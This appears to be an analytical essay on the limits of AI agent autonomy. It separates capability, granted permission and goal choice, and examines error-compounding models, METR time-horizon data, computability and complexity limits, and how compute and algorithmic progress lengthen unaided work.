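# How autonomous future AI systems could become, and what research could show about the limits

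## What autonomy means in an AI system, and what would count as a limit

An AI system is autonomous to the extent that it decides and acts without human direction. A chatbot that answers one question and then waits has very little autonomy, while a program that takes a request, spends all day searching the web and writing and running code, and then delivers finished software has much more. People disagree about whether autonomy has a limit, partly because they read the evidence differently and partly because they mean different things by "autonomy".

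### The working parts

The core of such a system is a model, a computer program that has learned patterns from huge amounts of data instead of following handwritten rules. The leading models are large language models, which take in text and produce text, including computer code. A model alone only produces output. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it tools that let it act, for example by running code, browsing or sending messages. The scaffold is the software that supplies the tools, keeps a memory and runs the loop in which the agent plans, acts, looks at the result and plans again.

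The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading companies. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasizes completing the task, while Anthropic describes language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", which emphasizes control over the method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes freedom from supervision part of the definition, describing agents that work "with little to no human oversight". This is a problem because a highly capable automated programmer would stop being an agent if its owner told it to ask permission. It is clearer to define an agent as a model with tools and to treat its independence as a separate property that varies by degree.

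Training compute is the total calculation developers use to make the model behind an agent, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Inference compute is the calculation the finished model uses while it works on a task. It grows when the model works for longer, especially when a "reasoning" model writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, finds that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from refining models after the main training run and from extra inference compute, and less from size alone.

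Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives the same performance for less compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the relation for inference as M = A × K, where K is raw inference compute, A is the efficiency of the methods and M is effective compute. Doubling A gives the agent as much effective compute as doubling its chips. A separate efficiency term for training combines with training compute to produce the model's capabilities.

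Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try tasks and adjusting it towards the attempts that score well. How far autonomy can go therefore depends heavily on which tasks can be scored. A checkable task is one a computer can score in seconds, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. A judgment task is one whose result needs expert assessment or shows its worth only later, such as choosing a new research direction. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article, which reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

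### Three things that go by one name

Suppose a coding agent could finish a day's programming alone, but must ask before each change it makes and never picks its own project. Whether it is autonomous depends on whether the word means being able to work alone, being allowed to act without asking, or choosing its own goals.

The agent's unaided capability, meaning what it can complete without human help, is high. To measure this, someone would copy the code into a sealed test environment, switch off the approval rule, give the agent the task and leave it alone until evening. Its granted latitude, meaning how much it may do without human approval, is close to zero. Its goal choice, meaning how far the agent, rather than a person, decides what to pursue, is zero or nearly so, because its employer assigns every project.

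Latitude, capability and choice of goal can each change while the other two stay the same. If the employer deletes the approval rule, the agent has more latitude but is no more capable. A better model under the same rule would be more capable but would still ask before every edit. The employer could also write "find whatever most needs fixing in this program and fix it", which gives the agent some choice of goal within that program. Goal choice is the hardest of the three to define, because any agent that plans has to pick subgoals. An agent told to make a login page faster may decide to rewrite a database query that nobody mentioned, and most people would call that a choice of means. Deciding that the company should drop the login page and build something else would be a choice of goal, and many cases fall in between.

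Some AI agents in industry can already do more than they are allowed to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil rates its agents on two scales: C1 to C5 for what an agent can do, and A1 to A5 for what the company authorises it to do. One agent, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data, is rated C4 because it can break the goal "find and fix data gaps" into steps and carry them out. The company runs it at A3, with a human approving consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data downstream. Zheng, Dong and colleagues call the difference "a deliberate governance choice". Even at A5, people still write the policies within which the agent operates, so an agent with the highest permission rating would still have little freedom to choose its own goals.

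### A ladder and a radar chart

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) contains the best-known scheme for classifying how much latitude an agent is granted. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without user involvement, and sort agents by the role left to the user. To show that this role can vary by itself, they hold everything else fixed: one model that can operate a computer, one set of tools (web browsing, code execution, document writing and screen control), one ordinary desktop computer, and one request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

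| Level and user's role | What happens to the request |
|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries, summarises reports on demand and completes lines of code. |
| 2. Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the work, and the user can take over any part at any time. |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user which literature deserves a closer look. The user can comment or pause it but may have no way to take over. |
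| 4. Approver | The agent shows its plan for information only. It turns to the user for a login, an access key or a yes to the report's format. |
| 5. Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. |

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A designer can require a highly capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a less capable one run alone on simple, well-defined work. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it may run all day without supervision.

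The claim seems right in one direction, since anyone can hold a capable agent back. Raising an agent's autonomy is different, because permission to work alone is of no use to an agent that cannot do the job. In Zheng and colleagues' scheme, an agent's capability level caps the permission level it may receive. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy, and the test they propose does not separate the two. In their "assisted evaluation", an agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it falls short of a pass mark, a standby user offers approvals, then advice, then further help until it passes, and the least help that suffices sets its level. But an agent too weak to finish alone and an agent ordered to wait for a sign-off would both fail the first round, and both might pass once approvals began. The test could then give them the same level, even though one lacks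 ability and the other lacks permission.

The "user" in the ladder may be another AI system, so an agent that gets a second agent's approval for every step ranks low in autonomy even if no person has directed the work. The ladder also defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, so it has no level for an agent that starts its own projects.

Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, in *INSYTE*, object to single ladders altogether. Carmakers, they point out, have resorted to labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" because the official rungs fit so badly, and a Level 3 car keeps a human in reserve where a Level 3 ship, under one maritime scheme, does not. Their own scheme scores a system from 0 to 5 on each of eight dimensions:

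- how little explicit instruction its design contains, and how well it adapts to change
- how many kinds of task it performs, and how complicated they are
- how varied its surroundings are, and how quickly they change
- how rarely a human must intervene, and how rarely a human must watch

The scores go on a radar chart with eight spokes, and the resulting shape is the classification. Each spoke has six possible scores, so there are 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible shapes.

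Separating intervention from monitoring is useful because a system may need almost no correction and still require constant monitoring by law. The coding agent would have a long spoke for complicated tasks and a short one for intervention, whereas a ladder would have to average the two or ignore one. INSYTE still doesn't fully separate capability from permission. Its intervention spoke measures how far a system "can, and is intended to" manage without a human, so one number covers both what the system can do and what it is meant to do. Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried the scheme on systems that included robotaxis, medical robots and air traffic control. They answered questions about how easy and useful it was, which doesn't show whether two assessors would give the same system the same scores.

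Capability has its own common measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the research nonprofit METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, meaning that the model could be expected to complete about half of the software tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours. The model itself might have needed only twenty minutes, and a machine that runs for a week may spend it on work that a person would finish in a morning. Horizons at 80% are much shorter, as Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph*. Newsroom America relays a magazine's remark that people have often misinterpreted METR's chart, and the method behind METR's estimates also has difficulties.

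### Four reasons an agent might stop

Suppose the coding agent fails to rebuild a company's whole payment system. Some part of the work may be impossible for any system, too expensive, not yet possible for present systems, or forbidden by people. These reasons can be indistinguishable to an observer who sees only that the payment system wasn't rebuilt.

Some tasks are impossible for any system, whatever its design or budget. For example, no forecaster, human or machine, can predict fair coin tosses correctly more than half the time in the long run. A proof, together with a check that its assumptions describe the real agent and the real task, points to a limit of this kind. No number of failures can establish one. A single genuine success by a machine or a person refutes the limit, although a person's success doesn't count if the proof covers only a particular type of machine.

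Running the same agent on the same task at several budgets can show whether cost is the limit. If success keeps rising with more compute, but the cost exceeds the value of the work before the agent becomes dependable, then cost is the limit, and cheaper chips or algorithmic progress would shift it. If success levels off, spending more on that agent doesn't help, and the limit is something else. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* discusses a measurement of this kind, in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and the total cost included both the agents and their experiments. It finds the result consistent with an "apple-picking" account, in which agents soon use up the easy improvements and the returns to further search collapse. Such a plateau might mean that no improvements remain, or only that this agent cannot find them.

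It is hard to show in advance that a shortfall is temporary, because the decisive evidence would be a later model, a different training method or a new scaffold succeeding at the same task. Until then, the best signs are indirect: people can do the task, no proof rules it out, and success on similar but easier tasks is rising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists things that most experts agreed AI could not do, including carrying out multi-day projects independently and doing useful household work with robots. The list reflects only evidence from before December 2025. The same experts observe that leading systems now pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, which they could not reliably do three years earlier.

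A model's failure with one scaffold and one inference budget is weak evidence of a lasting limit, because the setup may be at fault. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared several scaffolds around OpenAI's coding agent Codex, keeping the model and its reasoning setting the same. One scaffold had the agent stop, report its difficulty and then continue. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, each scaffold with a higher average score also spent more on inference. It is unclear whether the extra spending caused the higher scores, since an agent that gets further also has more chances to spend.

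Permission is the easiest of the four to test, at least in principle. Researchers can lift the rule inside a sealed copy of the environment and see whether the agent finishes the task. If it does, the limit was a human decision. When withholding permission is wise, the reason is often the action itself. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action and what it would take to reverse it, not on who authorised it.

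In practice, chosen restrictions and limits in capability can overlap. ExxonMobil has a second agent, which advises engineers on oil wells. Zheng and colleagues rate it C3, capable of carrying out tasks, but the company lets it only recommend, partly because nobody can retrieve wrongly sized equipment once it is down the well. In the sensor-data system, the designers also keep each component's chain of reasoning to three or four steps because, they say, language models are still unreliable over longer chains. The designers chose that restriction, but it rests on a shortfall in capability, so better models would weaken the case for it. Better models would not make the equipment in the well easier to retrieve.

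## Mathematical arguments about long tasks and unsolvable problems

ExxonMobil's designers kept chains of reasoning short because of a worry that can be expressed in a simple formula. Suppose a task has H steps, the agent gets each step right with probability r (its per-step reliability), a mistake at one step doesn't change the odds at the next, and a single mistake makes the whole task fail. The agent's chance of finishing the task is then r^H.

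The agent has an even chance of success at the length H where r^H = ½. Taking logarithms gives H = ln 2 / (−ln r). The same calculation works for any other success rate.

| Per-step reliability r | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Cutting the error rate tenfold lengthens the task tenfold, whatever success rate is required. An agent with any fixed r below 1 will almost surely fail if the task is long enough. But the formula sets no limit on how long a task a future agent could finish, because it doesn't limit how much r can improve. The right-hand column shows that high reliability requires much shorter tasks. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task can reach 99% success only on a task of one step.

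### Do errors really compound?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years, made the best-known argument of this kind against language models in talks in 2023. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. LeCun concluded that the problem lies in the models' design and that only a major redesign would fix it.

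The algebra is correct, but the premise that an answer stays wrong once it has gone wrong is weak. A coding agent can write a faulty line, run the tests, read the error message and rewrite the line, which returns it to the set of correct answers. Reasoning models do something similar in their own text when they detect a mistake and restart a calculation.

The model can easily account for repair. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but catches and fixes 90% of its errors before they do any harm, the rate of harmful errors drops to 0.1%, and the even-odds length rises from 69 steps to 693. If it catches and fixes 99%, the length rises to 6,931. The agent's chance of success is still r^H, but with a higher r. To keep even odds as H grows, the harmful error rate has to fall in proportion, to about 0.69/H. That is much easier when a test suite exposes mistakes within seconds than when they come to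 light a year later.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) applied checking to every move of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. A model that got 99.9% of moves right and never corrected its mistakes would have about a 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ chance of completing this solution without an error. Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to a small model for each move, giving it only the current position, the previous move and instructions for choosing the next one. They sampled answers for each move until one led every other by a fixed number of votes, and discarded overlong or badly formatted replies, which they treated as signs of faulty reasoning. The system made every move correctly.

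This can work because requiring even a small lead in the vote can make errors very rare. If there are only two possible answers, the right one comes up with probability p, and the winner needs a lead of m votes, then the right answer wins with probability p^m / (p^m + (1 − p)^m). With p = 0.99 and a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 steps, which gives roughly a one-in-three chance of a perfect million-step run. With a lead of four, the chance is about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

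But few tasks allow this. Somebody must already know how to divide the job into small steps, as Meyerson and colleagues did when they put the procedure in the prompt. Correct answers must match one another so that a program can count votes, whereas two good designs for a payment system would differ. The model must also give the right answer more often than any other, because if it tends to make the same mistake, voting makes that mistake certain. And repeating a step must require only compute, which rules out tasks like drilling a well. Bookkeeping and file conversion often meet these conditions, but deciding which steps a job needs usually doesn't, so the method makes execution reliable without improving planning.

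### The half-life model

Steps are hard to count, because a manager may see one step where a programmer sees fifty. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) instead measures a task's length in the minutes a skilled human would need, as time horizons do, and assumes that an agent runs the same risk of failing in each minute. The probability of success then falls exponentially with task length, like radioactive decay, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

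Ord judged that this curve fits METR's test results about as well as the two-parameter curve METR uses, with only one parameter. Under this model, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon for any agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That is a ratio of 0.25, which is close enough given the noise.

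Claude Opus 4.5 fit less well. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes and its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. The 50% horizon is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (METR, 2026). In March, METR (2026) also reported a modelling mistake whose correction cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Reducing the 50% horizon by the full 20% and leaving the 80% horizon unchanged raises the ratio only to 0.12.

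By then Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had abandoned the constant failure rate. He changed his mind because of a reanalysis of METR's data with the Weibull curve, which has a second parameter, k. The failure rate falls as a task goes on if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI models and were about 0.37 for humans. Under this curve the ratio of the two horizons is 0.32 raised to the power 1/k, or 0.15 when k is 0.6. Opus 4.5's ratio implies a k near 0.48, but its fitted k looked similar to the other models', and Ord admitted he was puzzled by this.

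The human results had bothered Ord from the start because they don't fit a constant failure rate. In METR's tests, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant failure rate would predict about 0.4% success. (Ord's 2025 text gives 6.25%, apparently by mistake, which understates the gap.) One explanation is that people are better at going back and fixing earlier mistakes. Another, which Ord also raised, is that the human curve combines people of different ability.

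### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

Pooling could explain the agents' curves too. For example, an agent might face a set of tasks in which 60% are easy, with a half-life of 18 hours, and 40% are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Its failure rate stays constant during each task. On tasks 27 minutes long, it succeeds at 98% of the easy ones and 54% of the hard ones, for an average of 80%. On tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, it succeeds at 83% of the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones, for an average of 50%. These made-up numbers reproduce both of Opus 4.5's horizons. The average failure rate appears to fall with task length only because almost all the successes on longer tasks come from easy ones.

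*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that whenever a curve of METR's type has an 80% horizon no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon, some mixture of tasks with constant failure rates produces exactly that curve. Mixtures of tasks whose failure rates rise during the work can produce it too. So the shape of the curve, however well measured, can't show that agents' failure rates fall as they work. Ord had made a version of this point in a 2025 footnote, so his later reversal looks too quick.

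There is good evidence that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. METR runs each agent on the same task several times. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) calculated that if the runs were independent and an agent's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes humans, about 60% of these sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The real figure was 83%. Agents tend to be either very likely or very unlikely to succeed at a given task. Some of this may come from how well a particular agent suits a particular task, since an agent may happen to know the one trick the task needs.

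Repeated runs can also help show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant within each task, two successes in two tries at a one-hour task are as likely as one success at a two-hour task of the same kind, and this remains true when averaged over tasks with different failure rates. The two successes are less likely than the single one if the rate falls during the task, and more likely if it rises. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's published runs and found no model whose uncertainty interval lay entirely on the falling side. The interval lay entirely on the rising side for all five leading models in the older data release and for nine of ten in the newer one, but for none of those ten when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. The test also assumes, among other things, that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, which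 the data cannot confirm. Even a real rise could mean either that errors accumulate or that a task's difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a person needs.

METR reads both Opus 4.5 horizons off a single curve fitted to all of the model's results, so the ratio between them only reflects how steep the curve is. METR warns that getting better at very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because those successes flatten the curve. Other ways of fitting the data give very different 80% horizons. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, modelled the spread of difficulty explicitly and, for what seems to be the same model, estimated an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length and about 5 minutes on tasks picked at random. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's own figure, on its newer task set, was 42 minutes.

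Ord's constant rate therefore doesn't describe success across METR's whole mix of tasks, but nobody has yet shown that it fails within a single task. The uncertainty is large for anyone who needs a dependable agent. Ord reports that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve implies, and both curves fit the data about equally well.

### Two experiments on long runs

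METR's tasks differ in many ways besides length. Two experiments from September 2026 used artificial tasks whose length the researchers could set directly.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four kinds of task, at lengths from 2 to 32 steps. The models had to update account balances through a series of transactions, track one variable among distractions, apply a series of edits to a short string, or use a tool to follow a hidden chain of nodes in which they could see each link only after inspecting the one before. A program checked every answer exactly. Mittal then compared three ways success might decline with length: geometrically (the r^H law), at a sudden threshold, or in a straight line. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In most of the rest, strong models stayed near perfect up to some length, and then their success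 rate dropped sharply.

Success rates fell most steeply on the chain-following task, the one most like real agent work. Seven of the nine models had perfect scores at two steps, but none succeeded more than a third of the time at sixteen. This decline doesn't look geometric. If r were constant, doubling the number of steps would square the success rate. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, succeeded 87% of the time at eight steps, so it should have succeeded about 75% of the time at sixteen, but its actual rate was 13%. The published rates all look like multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from about fifteen trials, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

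Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell during long runs, from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, which contradicts a constant r. Some of that fall may come from earlier mistakes, because a model that carries a wrong balance forward will get later balances wrong even if it makes no new error. The agents rarely recovered after a first mistake. LeCun's argument depends on this failure to recover, but Mittal's evidence for it comes from models that are now old or small. The three commercial ones were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku.

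The paper's projections are best ignored. From an average r of 0.61, Mittal projects 42% success at eight steps and 24% at a hundred, but 0.61⁸ is about 2% and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is practically zero. Calculating r^H for each model and task and then averaging the results could produce numbers like Mittal's, because a few near-perfect cases would keep the average high. If Mittal did this, the projections are another example of the mixture effect.

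Long tasks also produce long transcripts, so Mittal tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the amount of text. In the ordinary condition, the model received one instruction per turn and could see the whole history. In the second, it received the same instructions but saw only a summary of the current state and the last few turns. In the third, it received all the instructions at once. Success fell fastest with the shortened history, and at about the same rate in the other two conditions. Mittal concludes that success falls because of the number of steps rather than the length of the text. The result is a reason not to cut an agent's history to save money, but it doesn't establish why success falls. Shortening the history also removed the model's record of its own work, and in the other two conditions more steps still meant more text.

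*Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) tested a simpler skill: applying the same simple operation to every record in a long list and writing out the results. The operations were adding numbers, sorting short lists of identifiers, looking up words in a dictionary and rearranging a table. The researchers varied the difficulty of each operation, the format of the input and the total length, which ranged from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens of input and output combined. Each model worked through up to 1,440 documents.

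Averaged over the models, accuracy per record fell by 62.8% in relative terms between the shortest documents and the longest. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, went from 91% of records correct to 55%. At the longest setting, it completed 41 of 240 documents without error, and four of the seven models that could handle that length completed none without error. Removing the line numbers cut accuracy on the sorting and lookup tasks by about two thirds at that setting. In the sorting task, models often wrote a correctly sorted list of the wrong identifiers, which suggests that they could sort but had lost their place.

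Those 41 perfect documents are hard to reconcile with r^H. A long document holds hundreds or thousands of records, and even at 99% accuracy per record, independent errors would leave only about 0.7% of 500-record documents perfect. DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged far below 99% and still completed 17% of them, so its errors must have been concentrated in some documents. The setup was also harsh, because Willette and colleagues told the models not to think before answering, switched off reasoning where they could, and provided no tools. A real agent could write a ten-line script to sort the identifiers and never lose its place. The experiment measures how well an unaided model keeps its attention on a long list, and Willette and colleagues say that it does not test planning or recovery.

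### Problems that no program can solve in general

The limits discussed so far would all shift with a better r, but others rest on mathematical proofs. The oldest comes from Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a decider existed, one could write a second program that feeds its own code to the decider and then does the opposite of what the decider predicts, looping forever if the output is "stops" and stopping if it is "loops". The decider would be wrong about that program whichever answer it gave. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs do, such as whether a program ever reveals a password, so no agent can perfectly audit all possible software.

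No human has a method that works for every program either, and if a computer could in principle simulate a brain, the theorem rules one out for people too. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that the theorem does not limit human mathematical insight, but few logicians agree. Programmers can manage without such a method because they never need to judge every possible program. They write code in styles that make proofs easier, and they accept checking tools that sometimes return "don't know".

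Undecidability applies only to whole classes of questions, and people have made surprising progress on individual questions within one such class, whether a given program ever stops. In 2024 an online collaboration settled which Turing machines with two symbols and five internal states ever stop when they start on a blank tape. The longest-running one that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. For some machines with six states, the question already involves unsolved problems in number theory. Using extra inference compute to run a program for longer may show that it stops, but no amount of running can show that it never will.

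Standard textbook planning problems can be solved in principle, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. In these problems, the world consists of facts that are either true or false, and each action needs certain facts to be true and changes others. With n facts there are 2^n possible situations, which for 100 facts is more than 10³⁰. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether any plan reaches a given goal is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody has proved that a fast method can't exist, so this limit, unlike Turing's, rests partly on a conjecture.

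Extra compute helps little with a problem of this kind. If each extra fact doubles the search, a million times more compute can handle only about 20 more facts. People face the same difficulty, but they manage because real problems have structure and because they accept plans that are good enough. For example, finding the shortest plan for restacking blocks into a given arrangement is hard, but anyone can put each misplaced block on the table and then build the new stacks, which takes at most twice the minimum number of moves. Specialised software can sometimes find the best solution. The route-planning program Concorde found a tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists, although the worst cases of that problem are believed to be intractable. An AI agent can use such a program, as an engineer can.

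Planning is harder when an agent can't see the full state of the world. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that if such an agent also has no deadline, no program can decide in every case whether some plan reaches the goal with more than a given probability. Setting a deadline makes the question decidable, though still very hard.

### Limits on a model of fixed size

Some proofs apply specifically to language models, so they would limit these models but not people. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, start from the fact that the amount of calculation a model does for each token is bounded, with a limit that depends on the length of the input and the size of the model. Answering a short question can take far more calculation than that. For example, checking by brute force whether a proposed route through 20 cities is the shortest would mean comparing about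 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. A model that answers immediately can't have done this calculation, so a correct answer must be guessed or remembered. Sikka and Sikka conclude that agents built on such models can't carry out tasks above a certain complexity or verify that someone else has done so.

The argument is sound for a model that must answer at once. But a model that writes a thousand tokens of working before it answers does roughly a thousand times as much calculation, and it can use what it has already written. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that an idealised version of the usual design can solve every problem solvable in polynomial time if it may write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens. Theorists usually treat such problems as the ones a computer can feasibly solve. The proof shows only that suitable settings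 of the model exist, and training may never produce them.

Sikka and Sikka anticipate the reply and answer that hard tasks need far more working than any realistic token budget allows. That may well be true, but then the limit is on how much working is practical, and tools weaken it. An agent that hands the route problem to a solver does very little of the calculation itself, and an agent that stores its notes in files can work with more text than it can hold at once. People without pencil and paper would do badly at these tasks too. The argument still has some force for verification, since an agent with no solver and no test to run can check an answer only by generating another.

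### Environments that nobody can predict

Even a capable agent can forecast a chaotic environment only so far ahead, whatever planning algorithm it uses. Small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially, so an initial error δ becomes δe^(λt) after time t, where λ is the growth rate. A forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some tolerance Δ, at t = ln(Δ/δ)/λ. This time grows only logarithmically with the precision of the initial measurement. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions ten times more precisely extends the forecast by about 6.6 days, and the next tenfold improvement adds only another 6.6. By contrast, a tenfold reduction in an agent's error rate per step lets it complete tasks about ten times longer with the same chance of success.

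The meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who founded the modern study of chaos, argued in 1969 that the atmosphere is even harder to predict, because errors at small scales grow faster than errors at large ones. If he was right, detailed weather forecasts could reach only about two weeks ahead, even with near-perfect instruments. This limit applies to humans and machines alike, and for both, many more sensors and much larger simulations would extend forecasts only a little.

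However, acting well often takes much less foresight than predicting well. A ship's captain can cross an ocean without a three-week forecast by checking the sky every morning and adjusting course. Similarly, an agent that can observe, act and correct needs to predict only as far ahead as its next correction. Tasks remain hard when corrections come late or can't be made at all, as with equipment already down an oil well.

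## How more compute and better algorithms lengthen unaided work

Uncorrected mistakes limit the length of the tasks an agent can finish, so developers can lengthen its unaided work by making those mistakes rarer. They can train a larger model, train it by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, let it use more computation while it works, or improve the software around it. All of these methods use compute, and better algorithms reduce how much they need.

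### From compute to longer tasks

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Larger models trained on more text predict better and make fewer mistakes at each step of a task. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Training methods barely differ within a family, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of compute. The time horizon grew roughly in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.45, so ten times the compute made it about 2.8 times as long. Under the r^H model, the error rate per step must have fallen by the same factor.

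The measurements were rough. Whitfill and colleagues ran only the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from other benchmarks. The gains also shrank among the largest models, though less so after they corrected for the balance between model size and the amount of training text.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to recover when its first idea fails, which predicting text doesn't directly teach. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained model, gave it problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for getting them right. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, the share of problems it solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers grew longer and it began to re-examine its own steps, although nobody had shown it worked examples of how to reason. Developers now train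 agents in much the same way, on tasks where the model writes code, runs it and sees the errors.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of industry-wide acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models. This finding doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because reasoning models also use far more inference compute on each answer.

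Extra inference compute can improve a model's results without any change to the model. When DeepSeek had the same model answer each competition problem 64 times and counted only the most common answer, the score rose from 71.0% to 86.7%. If a test suite can identify a correct solution, repeated attempts help even when most of them fail. An agent with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

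Real attempts are seldom independent, though. METR found in repeated runs that an agent tends to succeed at a given task either nearly every time or hardly ever, so ten attempts often achieve little more than one.

A scaffold can divide work among several agents and store notes outside the model. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent saves its plan to an external memory, splits a question into parts and assigns them to other agents that search in parallel. This system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so much of the benefit may have come from extra inference compute that the scaffold used well. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that code interpreters, automatic checks and scaffolds, rather than larger models, probably produced much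 of the recent advance in software tasks. The effects of models and tools are hard to separate, because a weak model often makes poor use of a good tool.

### How fast compute and algorithms are improving

Training compute for leading models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, according to a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that Whitfill and colleagues cite. Researchers can estimate a model's training compute fairly directly from the number of chips, their speed and how long the training ran.

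Algorithmic progress is harder to measure, because the yearly reduction in compute depends on which result researchers hold constant. Researchers estimate that the compute needed to predict text equally well falls by a factor of about 3 each year. This estimate covers improvements in pretraining but leaves out most of the gains from reinforcement learning. For equal benchmark scores, the estimate is a factor of about 6, because the scores also reflect later training and better-chosen data.

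The highest estimates, from 16x to 60x a year, measure how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model's score falls. Matching a score is easier than setting a new record, because a developer that is catching up can train on the leader's outputs and already knows which methods work. These estimates are therefore better evidence of how quickly the compute needed for a known ability falls than of how quickly new abilities appear.

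Whitfill and colleagues also estimated algorithmic progress from time horizons. They worked out how much of the growth in horizons compute could explain and attributed the rest to algorithms, which gave about 3.5x a year. But their 95% interval runs from about 1.9x to 37x, which includes 3x, 6x and 16x.

### If compute stopped growing

Suppose that training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year. Effective compute then grows 15x a year, or about 3.9 doublings. The time horizon in METR's tests has recently doubled roughly every 3.6 months, or about 3.3 times a year. Under these assumptions, each doubling of effective compute has come with about 0.85 doublings of the time horizon.

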